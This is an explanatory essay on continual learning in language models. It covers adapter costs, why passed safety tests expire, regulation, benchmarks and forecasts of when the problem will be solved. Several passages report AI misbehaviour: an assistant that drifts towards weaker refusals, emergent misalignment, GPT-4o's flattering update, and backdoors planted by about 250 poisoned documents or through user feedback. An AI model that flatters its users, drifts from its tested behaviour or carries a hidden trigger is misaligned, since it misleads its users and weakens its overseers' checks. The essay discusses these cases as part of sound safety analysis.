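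Sharing has drawbacks too. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter is about 1 per cent of the model's size, or 2 GB for a 200 GB model, so 500 adapters would take up a terabyte. Small adapters also run more slowly when they share a batch with large ones. In one test, the wait for the first token rose by 84 per cent at the slow end of the range.

Sparse models make the memory problem worse because they divide their layers into many "experts", and each expert may need its own adapter. Chen and colleagues calculate that 95 adapters for Llama 3 70B fit in 100 GB of memory, but only 16 for Qwen3 30B-A3B, a sparse model with less than half as many weights. They therefore keep the adapters on a separate server that several copies of the base model share. On average, this setup could handle about three times as many requests within its limits on delay.

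Adapters make customer-specific learning affordable for small customers. A customer that requires deeper changes than an adapter can hold may need a private copy of the model and enough traffic to justify the cost of running it.

### Why a passed test expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a model that keeps learning can drift away from the version that passed its tests. Its example is a programming assistant that refuses to write malicious software in its tests and then starts learning from its users. Many people who object to a refusal have a good reason, such as testing their own company's security. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less often, including when users have bad reasons. It may also become better at exploiting software flaws because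 security researchers discuss them with it. The test report eventually stops describing the assistant accurately, even though no single update looks dangerous.

This is a thought experiment, but one-off training has already produced similar surprises. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, mention a model that started talking about goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "nerdy" personality. A more serious case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In these cases, developers and researchers could examine the result before training further. A model that updates every few hours might build on such a change before anyone noticed.

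People could also cause harmful changes on purpose. Patel asks how a developer that merges lessons from many users would stop some of them from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. An experiment that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2025 suggests that a few malicious users might be enough, even among millions. About 250 malicious documents planted a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the documents were part of the pretraining text, so it is unclear how far the result applies to user feedback.

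A developer can limit how much any one account contributes to an update and discard unusual feedback. These measures may not catch an attacker who spreads poisoned feedback over many ordinary-looking conversations. Customer-specific learning contains the damage better, since poisoned feedback affects only the customer it came from.

### How much delay each safeguard adds

Regression tests check that an update hasn't damaged what worked before. Cursor runs them on every new version of Composer within its five-hour cycle, so automatic tests need not delay updates much. But they catch only the faults they are designed to catch. When Composer began avoiding risky edits by asking questions, Jackson and colleagues noticed by monitoring the model in use. Expert testers can look for less obvious faults, but they need days or weeks.

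A developer can also stage an update by giving it to a small share of users first. If a fault appears in a proportion p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault at least once, a test needs about 3/p conversations, where p is the share of conversations the fault affects. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 conversations to find. A service with ten million conversations a day that sends 1 per cent of them to the new version would reach that number in about seven hours. A customer-specific model with 200 conversations a day would need 150 days, and the model would have changed again by then. Someone also has to recognise the fault, and the trial users of GPT-4o's flattering update apparently did not.

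Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, doesn't delay an update's release, but the developer loses whatever the model has learned since that version. If a model updates every five hours and a fault is found after a week, the developer has to discard about 33 newer versions. It could instead retrain without the harmful data, if it had logged what went into each update. The Oxford Initiative suggests making such logs compulsory. Old versions take less space to store as adapters. At the sizes Jaiswal and colleagues give, 33 adapters would take up 66 GB per customer, compared with 6.6 TB for full copies of the model.

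For models that learn separately for each user, Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test thoroughly after every update. They propose testing the learning process before release, by letting many copies learn from simulated users and pausing them at intervals to see how they have changed. The results could be used to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change and stops its learning if necessary. They acknowledge that this might fail if small differences in experience lead to very different behaviour. Harmless results in simulation would then be weak evidence of how a copy would behave after learning from a real user.

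A less demanding option, proposed by the Oxford Initiative, is to require new tests only once a model has moved a certain distance from the version that passed. One way to measure that distance would be the KL divergence between the two versions' answers to a fixed set of questions. This approach would add almost no delay while changes stayed small, but the questions would have to cover whatever the update might damage, because measuring divergence on the new task alone can miss that damage.

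### Rules for systems that learn after release

Patel thinks it would be a mistake to write safety rules into law now. Most proposals rely on a gap between training and release, when regulators can require tests. A model that changes every day has no such gap, and Patel worries that the law would entrench a testing method that no longer fits. If governments want to evaluate developers, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections of their risks.

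Inspections would not delay updates, but a model that changed every five hours would go through 144 versions in a 30-day month and about 430 in a quarter. A harmful version could reach everyone the day after an inspection. This is the main argument for testing before each update. Cursor's practice answers part of the objection that such tests cause delay. Patel is more persuasive about slow expert evaluations, which a developer can't repeat several times a day. Running automatic tests before every update, and expert evaluations at regular intervals or after a large drift, would address most of his concerns without leaving weeks of updates unchecked. His timing is also debatable. According to the Oxford Initiative's January 2026 post, continual learning in leading models was still fairly far off by the standards of AI. Until it arrives, tests before release remain useful.

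The EU's AI Act already allows for systems that keep learning. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must normally put it through a new assessment after any substantial modification. But changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The provider must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A hiring tool could create one by learning from the careers of people it had recommended.

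These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A general assistant is not high-risk merely because it learns. Separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, require developers of the most capable ones to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. According to the Act's preamble, developers should continue this work throughout a model's life.

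The United States has a working scheme of this kind for medical devices. In December 2022 Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, and two years later the agency issued final guidance for devices that use AI. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse might plan to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The plan could require each new version to catch at least as many real emergencies on a fixed set of cases. If a version passed, the maker could release it without applying to the FDA again, but a change outside the plan might need a new application.

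The scheme takes extra work at the start but avoids a regulatory review for each planned update. It suits a device with one purpose, because the manufacturer knows what will change and how to measure it. The developer of a general assistant can't list in advance what the assistant will learn from ten thousand workplaces. The developer could more easily specify what must stay the same, such as which requests the assistant refuses, how well it does on a fixed set of tasks, and whether it keeps each customer's information from other customers.

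## How continual learning is measured, and what the tests show

Developers can use regression tests to check whether an update has damaged a model. But neither these tests nor the benchmark scores that developers usually publish with a new release can show whether the model gets better at its work with experience.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss it

An ordinary benchmark is a collection of separate problems. The tester clears the model's context window after each one and reports the average score. In SWE-bench, for example, a model fixes real bugs in open-source software. A programmer who had fixed ten bugs in one project would find the eleventh easier because she would know how the code was organised. The model starts the eleventh with no memory of the first ten, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether it could have learned from them.

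In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), the Berkeley researcher Parth Asawa describes the same thing happening in products. A coding agent may run 60 commands to look through a project and then run them all again in the next session, whereas a person would have a rough picture of the code after one or two tasks.

One general scoring scheme does include long-term learning. In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided human intelligence into ten broad abilities, following a standard theory in psychology, and made each worth ten points out of a hundred. One of the ten is long-term memory storage, which covers remembering associations, the gist of an experience and exact wording. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, but both got zero for long-term memory storage. The paper treats long context windows as a workaround for this gap, not a solution.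 Models with frozen weights would be expected to score zero. The result doesn't help compare one way of learning with another, and the scores predate every model released in 2026.

### Measuring forgetting and transfer

The standard measures come from research on much smaller networks. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed testing a model on every task after each stage of training. Suppose a model learns three tasks in turn and gets these invented scores:

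| When tested | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| After learning task 1 | 80 | 36 | 41 |
| After learning task 2 | 65 | 70 | 44 |
| After learning task 3 | 60 | 68 | 75 |

The final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (60 + 68 + 75)/3, or about 67.7.

Backward transfer measures what later training did to earlier tasks. The model scored 80 on task 1 just after learning it and 60 at the end, and its score on task 2 went from 70 to 68:

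backward transfer = ((60 − 80) + (68 − 70)) / 2 = −11

A negative figure means that the model forgot. The figure can also be positive, if learning a later task improves an earlier one.

Forward transfer measures whether earlier training helps with tasks that the model hasn't trained on yet. The model's score on task 2 was 30 before any training and 36 just before it started learning that task. On task 3 the score went from 40 to 44:

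forward transfer = ((36 − 30) + (44 − 40)) / 2 = 5

Each of these numbers can mislead on its own. A model that learned nothing from its training would have a backward transfer of zero, which looks better than −11, because its scores would never change. A model that scored 75 on all three tasks from the start and learned nothing more would have a higher final average than the model in the table.

### Eight methods under the same conditions

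Researchers at Berkeley, the investment firm Capital Fund Management and elsewhere applied this kind of testing to language models in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026). Earlier studies had mostly tested each method differently, which made it hard to compare rewriting the prompt with changing the weights. In this study, every method started with the same model, Qwen3-8B, and went through the same stages in the same order with the same computing budget. Between stages, a method could change anything, including the prompt, the weights or a small added component.

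The researchers tested eight methods of four kinds. GEPA and ACE rewrite the text the model reads. Supervised fine-tuning and a form of self-distillation train the model on prepared answers. GRPO and SDPO train it on its own attempts. Cartridges and a version of test-time training compress what the model has read.

In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then answer questions about company finances, then answer biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40 per cent, but lost nearly all of that gain while adapting the prompt to biology. Keeping the weights frozen evidently doesn't prevent forgetting if a method keeps rewriting the prompt. Only self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above the original model's. The two compression methods forgot less than GEPA but learned little.

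The results were different when the facts themselves changed. The researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026, and had the model learn 500 changed facts at each stage. They tested it on both the changed facts and facts that had stayed the same, scoring answers from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched the right ones. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, with 0.24 by the end, because it wrote them straight into the prompt, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

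This is surprising, given how well Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues taught a model about the natural disasters of 2025 by self-distillation. But they used far more training text than the 500 short questions and answers in this experiment. Their teacher was also the current model with a correct example in view, whereas the teacher here was the model as the previous stage had left it, which pulls the student back towards its old beliefs. That helps when the old knowledge is still right, as in the first experiment, but hurts when some of it is out of date.

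GRPO handled the changed facts best among the methods that train all the weights, but its average score was only 1.6 points higher than the original model's. It also relied on repeated attempts and known answers, which ordinary use doesn't provide.

A third experiment tested whether a model could build up knowledge from weak evidence. The model used companies' annual reports to predict whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on one year of reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020. Before training, it was right about half the time. With self-distillation, its accuracy on later years reached about 62 per cent by the end of the sequence, though I would be cautious about that figure. GRPO and both prompt methods made it worse at predicting later years.

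The same model stayed at about 50 per cent on the years it had already trained on, no better than guessing. As the sequence went on, fewer later years were left to test it on.

The last experiment was closest to everyday use. An agent worked through chains of steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. The 8-billion-weight model at first completed no chain longer than one step. After supervised fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful runs, rather than its own, it completed 40 per cent of three-step chains but only 6.7 per cent of ten-step ones.

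No method did well in all four experiments. The ranking might change with a larger model, since self-distillation has worked better in larger models. The researchers also ran Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

### Separating learning from ability

Continual learning would matter most commercially in leading models, but these are also the models whose existing ability is easiest to mistake for learning. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by running every system twice on the same sequence of problems, once with its memory kept from problem to problem and once with its memory wiped before each one. The gain is the difference between the two scores.

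One of their six tasks consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those 15 queries that the agent used. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries on later questions.

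Suppose one model needs 12 queries for a typical question without memory, which earns 0.2, and 6 with memory, which earns 0.6. A stronger model needs 6 either way. With memory switched on, both earn 0.6, but only the weaker model has learned anything. To compare tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

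This gives (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5 for the weaker model and zero for the stronger one.

The other tasks also contain a pattern to discover. An agent repairs 19 faults in two software projects, and scores higher for using fewer steps. It maps radio transmitters from 90 scans, although some transmitters stop transmitting for long periods. It plays 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits, such as calling every bet. It makes 12 rounds of sales forecasts for a furniture retailer while seeing only one shop's figures at a time. In the last task, it estimates survival rates for an invented disease from five medical studies, each with its own biases and terminology. Two or three experts in the relevant field reviewed each task for realism.

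In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *Continual Learning Bench*, which the data company developed with the Berkeley group, listed twelve systems. A reward of 0 means a system does as well as GPT-5.4 does without memory, and 1 is the maximum. The cost is for one run through all six tasks.

| How the system remembers | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.196 | 0.241 | $30 |
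| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.241 | $39 |
| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.183 | 0.195 | $50 |
| Mem0 (retrieved notes) | GPT-5.4 | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.132 | 0.182 | $32 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.092 | 0.155 | $8 |
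| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 0.066 | 0.077 | $63 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 0.057 | 0.120 | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.003 | 0.081 | $13 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −0.076 | 0.036 | $15 |

The best systems captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. The order near the top is uncertain because the margin of error on the reward in the paper was about 4 points out of 100 for the top system and 9 for the second. The paper's figures differ somewhat from the leaderboard's.

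Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The rewards support this, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 had a higher gain than the full history. Since Mem0's reward was lower, it must have done worse than plain GPT-5.4 on at least some tasks when its memory was wiped. Measuring gain keeps us from mistaking a strong model for a good learner, but a system can also have a high gain because it works badly without its memory, so gain has to be read together with reward.

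The full history also has an advantage here because the sequences are short enough for most of the record to fit in the context window. A record of a year of office work would not fit.

The top system clearly improved at sales forecasting and mapping transmitters, but barely at poker, software repairs or the medical studies. The poker result is striking because a person would soon notice an opponent who calls every bet. Models also tended to stick with early conclusions. Halfway through the database task, a migration changes the layout, for instance by adding a new price column but keeping the outdated one. According to Asawa, some models struggled to revise what they had learned even after being told about the migration.

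None of the twelve systems uses a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, although Snorkel AI lists results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on other benchmarks. In the June interview with Snorkel AI, Asawa said that Anthropic had run the benchmark with its newer model Fable, which managed its own notes and did better than Opus or Sonnet. He took this as support for the benchmark. But Fable is also a stronger model, so a higher reward alone would not show that it learns better.

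### When earlier tasks help with later ones

An agent can't learn much from a sequence of tasks that have nothing in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore controls how its tasks are related. In a "compositional" stream, later tasks reuse parts of earlier ones. For example, an agent might write a function that tidies up phone numbers and later need it in a program that merges two customer lists. In a "naive" stream, nothing guarantees that earlier work will be useful.

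ReAct, a standard agent with no memory of earlier tasks, scored 44.8 per cent accuracy in both kinds of stream, according to Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, a table of results from the study. In the compositional stream, MemProbe, a memory system that Shu and colleagues built, reached 66.7 per cent, and another memory system, ExpRAG, reached 62.5. In the naive stream, no memory system beat ReAct. A researcher who used only naive streams could therefore conclude that memory is useless, or that all memory designs are equally good.

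The agents' learning also did not carry over much to new problems. Shu and colleagues tested accuracy on coding problems outside the stream and recorded 71.7 per cent after a compositional stream and 70.8 per cent after a naive one. The banking agent's notes similarly did not carry over much to new problems.

*ContinualSkillBench*, another test from 2026, has 100 linked tasks of increasing difficulty in each of five fields. Agents generally did better when they worked through the tasks in order, but the size of the gain varied widely between models and fields.

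*MemDev-Bench* (2026) tests programming agents on the histories of real software projects. One part examines 68 tasks that an agent without memory had failed three times in a row. Without memory, the agent's repairs passed 18.1 per cent of the tests that the original fault had caused to fail, compared with between 23.2 and 28.6 per cent across 18 set-ups with memory. Memory helped the agent find the right lines and make better changes to them, but seldom led it to more of the right files. Choosing tasks that the agent had failed without memory may slightly exaggerate the benefit, because some of those failures were probably bad luck.

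Memory can also harm performance. *Useful memories become faulty* describes agents that wrote lessons from their own work and then failed at tasks they had already solved. It recommends keeping a selection of the original records instead of relying on lessons alone. This may be another reason systems with the full history did well in Continual Learning Bench, since a bad summary can't replace evidence the system can still read.

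### From a hundred problems to months of work

None of these tests follows an agent through months of real work. The longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench is 120 hands of poker, while Patel's imaginary editor took six months to become good. An agent could perform well on a hundred problems and still go wrong over ten thousand, as its notes multiplied or small changes to its weights added up.

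Outsiders can't freely retrain Claude or Gemini, so their tests of leading models mostly compare ways of storing and selecting text. Tests that change the weights use small open models such as Qwen3-8B. Neither kind of test shows how well a leading model would learn if its weights changed with use. Cursor's figures come from a commercial model that keeps training on real use, but they measure how programmers responded to its edits, not whether it retained everything it had learned before.

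The tests often provide better feedback than a system would get at work. A database returns its result at once, and every poker hand ends with chips won or lost. Systems learned least on the medical task, which gives the agent no score between rounds. Asawa and colleagues attribute this result to misleading correlations in the studies, but the shortage of feedback probably made learning harder too.

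It is also unclear how good a score of 0.24 is, because the leaderboard has no human result to compare it with. Snorkel AI is working on human baselines for some of the tasks. The best systems would be much closer to human learning if experienced analysts captured 40 per cent of the available gain than if they captured 90 per cent.

Newer tests come closer to office work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 series of five linked assignments from 89 professional roles, with nearly 24,000 input files and mock versions of 19 applications. More than 50 industry experts created the assignments, and an automated evaluator grades the results against human-written criteria. The assignments are realistic, but a series of five tests learning only over a short stretch of work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) uses small machine-learning research projects as tasks and measures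 whether earlier projects change where an agent starts, what it tries and how well it finishes. AI Engineer's *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a talk by Asawa, mentions plans to extend Continual Learning Bench to longer tasks, open models and methods that change the weights.

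## How close researchers and developers think a solution is

Tests of continual learning show only modest gains, yet some AI developers have predicted a solution as early as 2026. Others don't expect one until the 2030s. Much of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution.

### What "solved" could mean

By the loosest standard, a developer achieves continual learning by selling a feature with that name, even if the feature doesn't change the model's weights. In June 2026 Patel mentioned a feature called "dreaming" found in leaked source code for Claude Code. He guessed that it would have the model write text files for itself, whereas he uses "dreaming" to mean practice in simulations.

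By a stricter standard, continual learning means that use changes the weights of a model in a real product. Cursor Tab did this in 2025, so by this standard the problem was solved before most of the forecasts below. Doing the same with a general-purpose assistant would be a much larger step, because the assistant has to learn different things from different people.

The strictest standard is that a system should learn a job as a person does. Bing Liu applies a standard of this kind, requiring a system to gather its own training data and work out what problem it is solving. Even this standard varies with which AI systems the speaker has in mind. Shibhansh Dohare, who studied networks that lose the ability to learn, told the publication Transformer that people who post about AI online are usually thinking only of language models. Many academics mean all AI systems, including robots, which can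 face a far wider range of situations than a model that handles only text.

Patel doubts that developers will solve continual learning all at once, by any standard. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he compares it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 didn't "solve" and which developers are still improving. He expects that by 2030 developers will have made significant progress on continual learning but won't have automated all office work, and that he will be pointing to other missing abilities.

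### Reasons to expect it soon

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that his company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a prominent researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reports that some people online wondered whether Anthropic knew something that other researchers didn't. It may have, but outsiders can't assess evidence that the company hasn't shared. Both men work for a company that raises money on the prospect of rapid progress, and "satisfying" could mean many things.

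*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is more openly optimistic. An overhang is unused ability that one missing piece could release. The post argues that language models already have two kinds of superhuman memory, the knowledge in their weights and the exact recall of what is in their context window, and lack only a way to move information from one to the other. It presents Titans and HOPE, the Google designs with parts that change during use, as possible ways to do this.

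The best evidence for HOPE comes from an experiment with a pretrained 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Google's researchers replaced some of its frozen parts with memory blocks that update at different speeds, then trained it on 15 billion more tokens. The model had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written material, one after the other. With standard in-context learning, it lost the first language when it was given the second. With three levels of memory, it did nearly as well as when it learned only one language. This partly answers the objection that HOPE works only as a tiny model built from scratch, though Llama 8B is far smaller than the leading models.

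The post says its conclusion depends on these methods working at scale, and that no leading model could yet update its weights by learning from use. It also reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has said future Gemini models could incorporate Titans. One reader's comment suggests that the main obstacle is data. Developers train models to handle long contexts on books, PDFs and snippets joined together, which rarely show anyone failing, getting feedback and improving. A network like Titans might already learn continually if it were trained on records that show this process. Collecting such records would be expensive but within the means of a large company, so if the comment is right, developers would need funding rather than a new method. Nobody has publicly tested this idea.

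Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks continual learning will require invention. He expects a major change in the algorithms behind language models and thinks the field is "three or four or five" important papers away from continual learning. His estimate doesn't give a timeline, because researchers can't plan when an important paper will appear.

Commentators also disagree about how quickly a good idea becomes a product. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks slow AI progress is quite likely, but suspects that the lack of continual learning will look permanent until someone finds a trick that solves it. His example is the use of reinforcement learning to make models reason step by step. Patel draws the opposite lesson, because the method looks simple in hindsight but still arrived about two years after GPT-4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,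 replying to Patel, estimates that most of that time went into having the idea and committing to it, and that implementing it took about four months. He thinks an advance of similar size could give models something as good as human learning on the job, though it would probably work differently. Even if his estimate is right, the four months start only once someone has found a method that works, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether that has happened.

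### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Patel thought in December 2025 that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Part of his argument was that developers pay an industry of suppliers to build practice environments where AI models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this spending would be a waste if AI models were about to learn such skills on the job.

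One reply is that teaching a common skill once, before release, is cheaper than teaching it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and other standard tools, but says that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company. Spending on this training is also weak evidence of when a solution will arrive, because a developer has to sell a competent model this year even if it expects a breakthrough next year. The practice continues. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, from November 2026, quotes Thinking Machines as saying that it trained the model on hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks.

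Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI), agrees that the missing ability is fundamental. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarises the interview he gave Patel in November 2025. Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research because more data and computing power would no longer bring leaps of the same kind. He thinks models generalise far worse than people do, and he estimated that a system able to learn as well as a human was five to twenty years away. His company has raised billions of dollars on the premise that a small research group can find what larger rivals have missed, so he too stands to gain if people accept this account.

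Liu and Ali Behrouz, who led the work on Nested Learning, gave no dates. Behrouz doubted that his own results were enough, and because he had good reason to promote them, his doubt is better evidence than most of the optimism. Liu judges machines by the standards of a field that has worked on the problem for decades.

In June 2026 Patel described what continual learning might look like at the end of 2027. A model would work beside someone for a full week within one context window, and the person would then give it a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the developer would distil what the model had learned into the weights that everyone uses. Each round would extend the model's skills to tasks close to those it could already do, until experience after release mattered more than training before it.

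This date is consistent with his estimate of five to ten years, because a model could improve every week and still learn much less from each week than a person would. The sketch's single rating for a week's work would do little to stop the model from learning to flatter users, as GPT-4o did in 2025. Patel also acknowledges that the learning might use a technique not yet known outside the companies.

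Sorted by what each person was predicting, the forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest:

| What would count | Forecaster | When made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product that a developer calls continual learning | Patel | December 2025 | Probably 2026 |
| A "satisfying" solution, not defined | Douglas | By January 2026 | 2026 |
| A general model that learns from its users' work | Patel | June 2026 | Possibly the end of 2027 |
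| Learning on the job as well as a person | Kokotajlo | Mid-2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Learning on the job as well as a person | Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 |
| Learning on the job as well as a person | Patel | December 2025 | Perhaps 2030 to 2035 |
| Learning as well as a person | Sutskever | November 2025 | 2030 to 2045 |

Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo, answering the same question, disagree most sharply. Patel had offered to bet at even odds on 2032 as the date when an AI could learn details and preferences on the job as well as a human can. Zvi was inclined to bet on an earlier date, but pointed out that they would first have to settle the terms. Without an agreed test, both sides could claim to have won after watching the same assistant at work in 2032.

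### Whether AI could find the solution itself

Kokotajlo's earlier date depends on AI systems speeding up AI research. In a reply Zvi quotes, he says he and Patel otherwise mostly agree. Once AI can program better than the best human programmers, he expects research to accelerate so much that an advance that feels like it belongs in 2032 would arrive in 2028.

Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher could discover how to learn from experience while lacking the basic learning abilities of a child. A commenter on his December essay replies that the automated researcher wouldn't need those abilities. It would only have to do ordinary research, such as writing code and interpreting experiments, five times faster, so that five to fifteen years of remaining work took one to three.

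OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of how far off a solution is. The company estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were good at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) but much worse at writing the code that serves models to users (25 per cent). OpenAI says people remain central to the work.

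If agents did a share s of all research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Setting s to the agents' success rate of 0.46 gives a speed-up of about 1.9, while a fivefold speed-up would need s to be 0.8. The 1.9 figure is probably too high, because the success rate isn't really a share of the work and large experiments take weeks however quickly someone writes the code. But the success rate doubled in seven months, and another rise of the same size would add more to the speed-up than the last one did, because the speed-up grows faster as s approaches 1.

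According to Zvi's *AI #193*, Anthropic said in its S-1 in November 2026 that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI. An S-1 is the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. A company has legal reasons to list every serious risk in such a filing, and commercial reasons to make its technology sound powerful. Still, Kokotajlo's mechanism looks more plausible than it did in 2025. This does not resolve Patel's doubt about whether faster research would solve this particular problem.

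### What had happened by December 2026

Developers released many new models in autumn 2026. Zvi's *AI #195* lists Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI, and Hydrogen and Neon from Google. In early December, Zvi's *AI #197* still called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. By then, none of these three companies, nor SSI or Thinking Machines, was known to have announced a general-purpose model that updates its weights from use. OpenAI promoted its autumn releases for qualities such as computer use, speed and price. A developer could be training on recent sessions without advertising it, but users would then have little reason to think their corrections had any effect.

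Douglas's prediction therefore looks wrong if a satisfying solution means a general model that learns by updating its weights. It is defensible only if well-kept notes count, and even on tests that allow notes, the best systems on the public leaderboard captured about a quarter of the possible gain. Patel more modestly predicted that developers would release something they called continual learning, and with a few weeks of the year left, that also seems not to have happened. Cursor's frequent retraining of Composer comes closest in substance, but Cursor calls it "real-time RL" and applies it only to programming.

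*AI 2027*'s prediction of ever more frequent updates has held up better. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. But the dates alone don't show whether the new training data came from use of the models.

Newer laboratories have not solved the problem either. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 laboratories founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product. Thinking Machines has released Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models. Customers can use it to train a model on their own work, but they have to prepare the data and run the training themselves. The company attributes the gains of its Inkling 2 Small model to better training before release.

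According to 机器之心, the investor Gavin Baker said in early August that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz then wrote that he had gained access to an unnamed model that would be the most important release of the year. People guessed that the model was SSI's because his firm has invested in the company, but that investment is also a reason to discount his praise. Later that day, the AI commentator Andrew Curran shared rumours, which he described as unverified, of a breakthrough in continual learning at a laboratory outside the leading group.

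Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also suggested that a launch was near, but none seems to have followed. In October, Singh could still describe SSI only by its goal and funding. The most specific account, גלעד's *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (2026) in the Hebrew edition of Globes, describes a product meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time. A model could do that with notes, an adapter or fast weights, so a launch would not by itself show that SSI had built a system that learns a job the way a person does.

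## How learning from all users could make a lead grow

The first developer to release a general-purpose model that learns from its users will probably have the best product for a while. That lead will widen by itself only if better quality attracts more use and the model learns more from the extra use, which requires pooling what it learns from different users.

### Who expects a runaway lead

In November 2025, Patel described to Satya Nadella copies of one model working throughout the economy, learning every job and merging what they learned. People can't merge their experience this way, and Patel thought the result might resemble an intelligence explosion. Nadella conceded that such a model would end the contest if everyone used it, but he saw programmers using several models and the market becoming less dependent on any one of them. He compared models to databases, which companies still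 buy in several types for different purposes. He expected continual learning to give the most-used models some advantage, which he called "data liquidity", but not in every field, country and type of customer at once.

This position suits Microsoft, which sells computing power for many companies' models. Nadella was also describing a market in which no general model learned from use, so his observation can't show what would happen once one did. Some firmer evidence comes from the interview's second interviewer, the analyst Dylan Patel, who estimated that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had fallen from well over half the market for AI coding tools to less than a quarter in a year. Heavy use did not protect Copilot, though nothing suggests that the models behind it were learning continually from that use.

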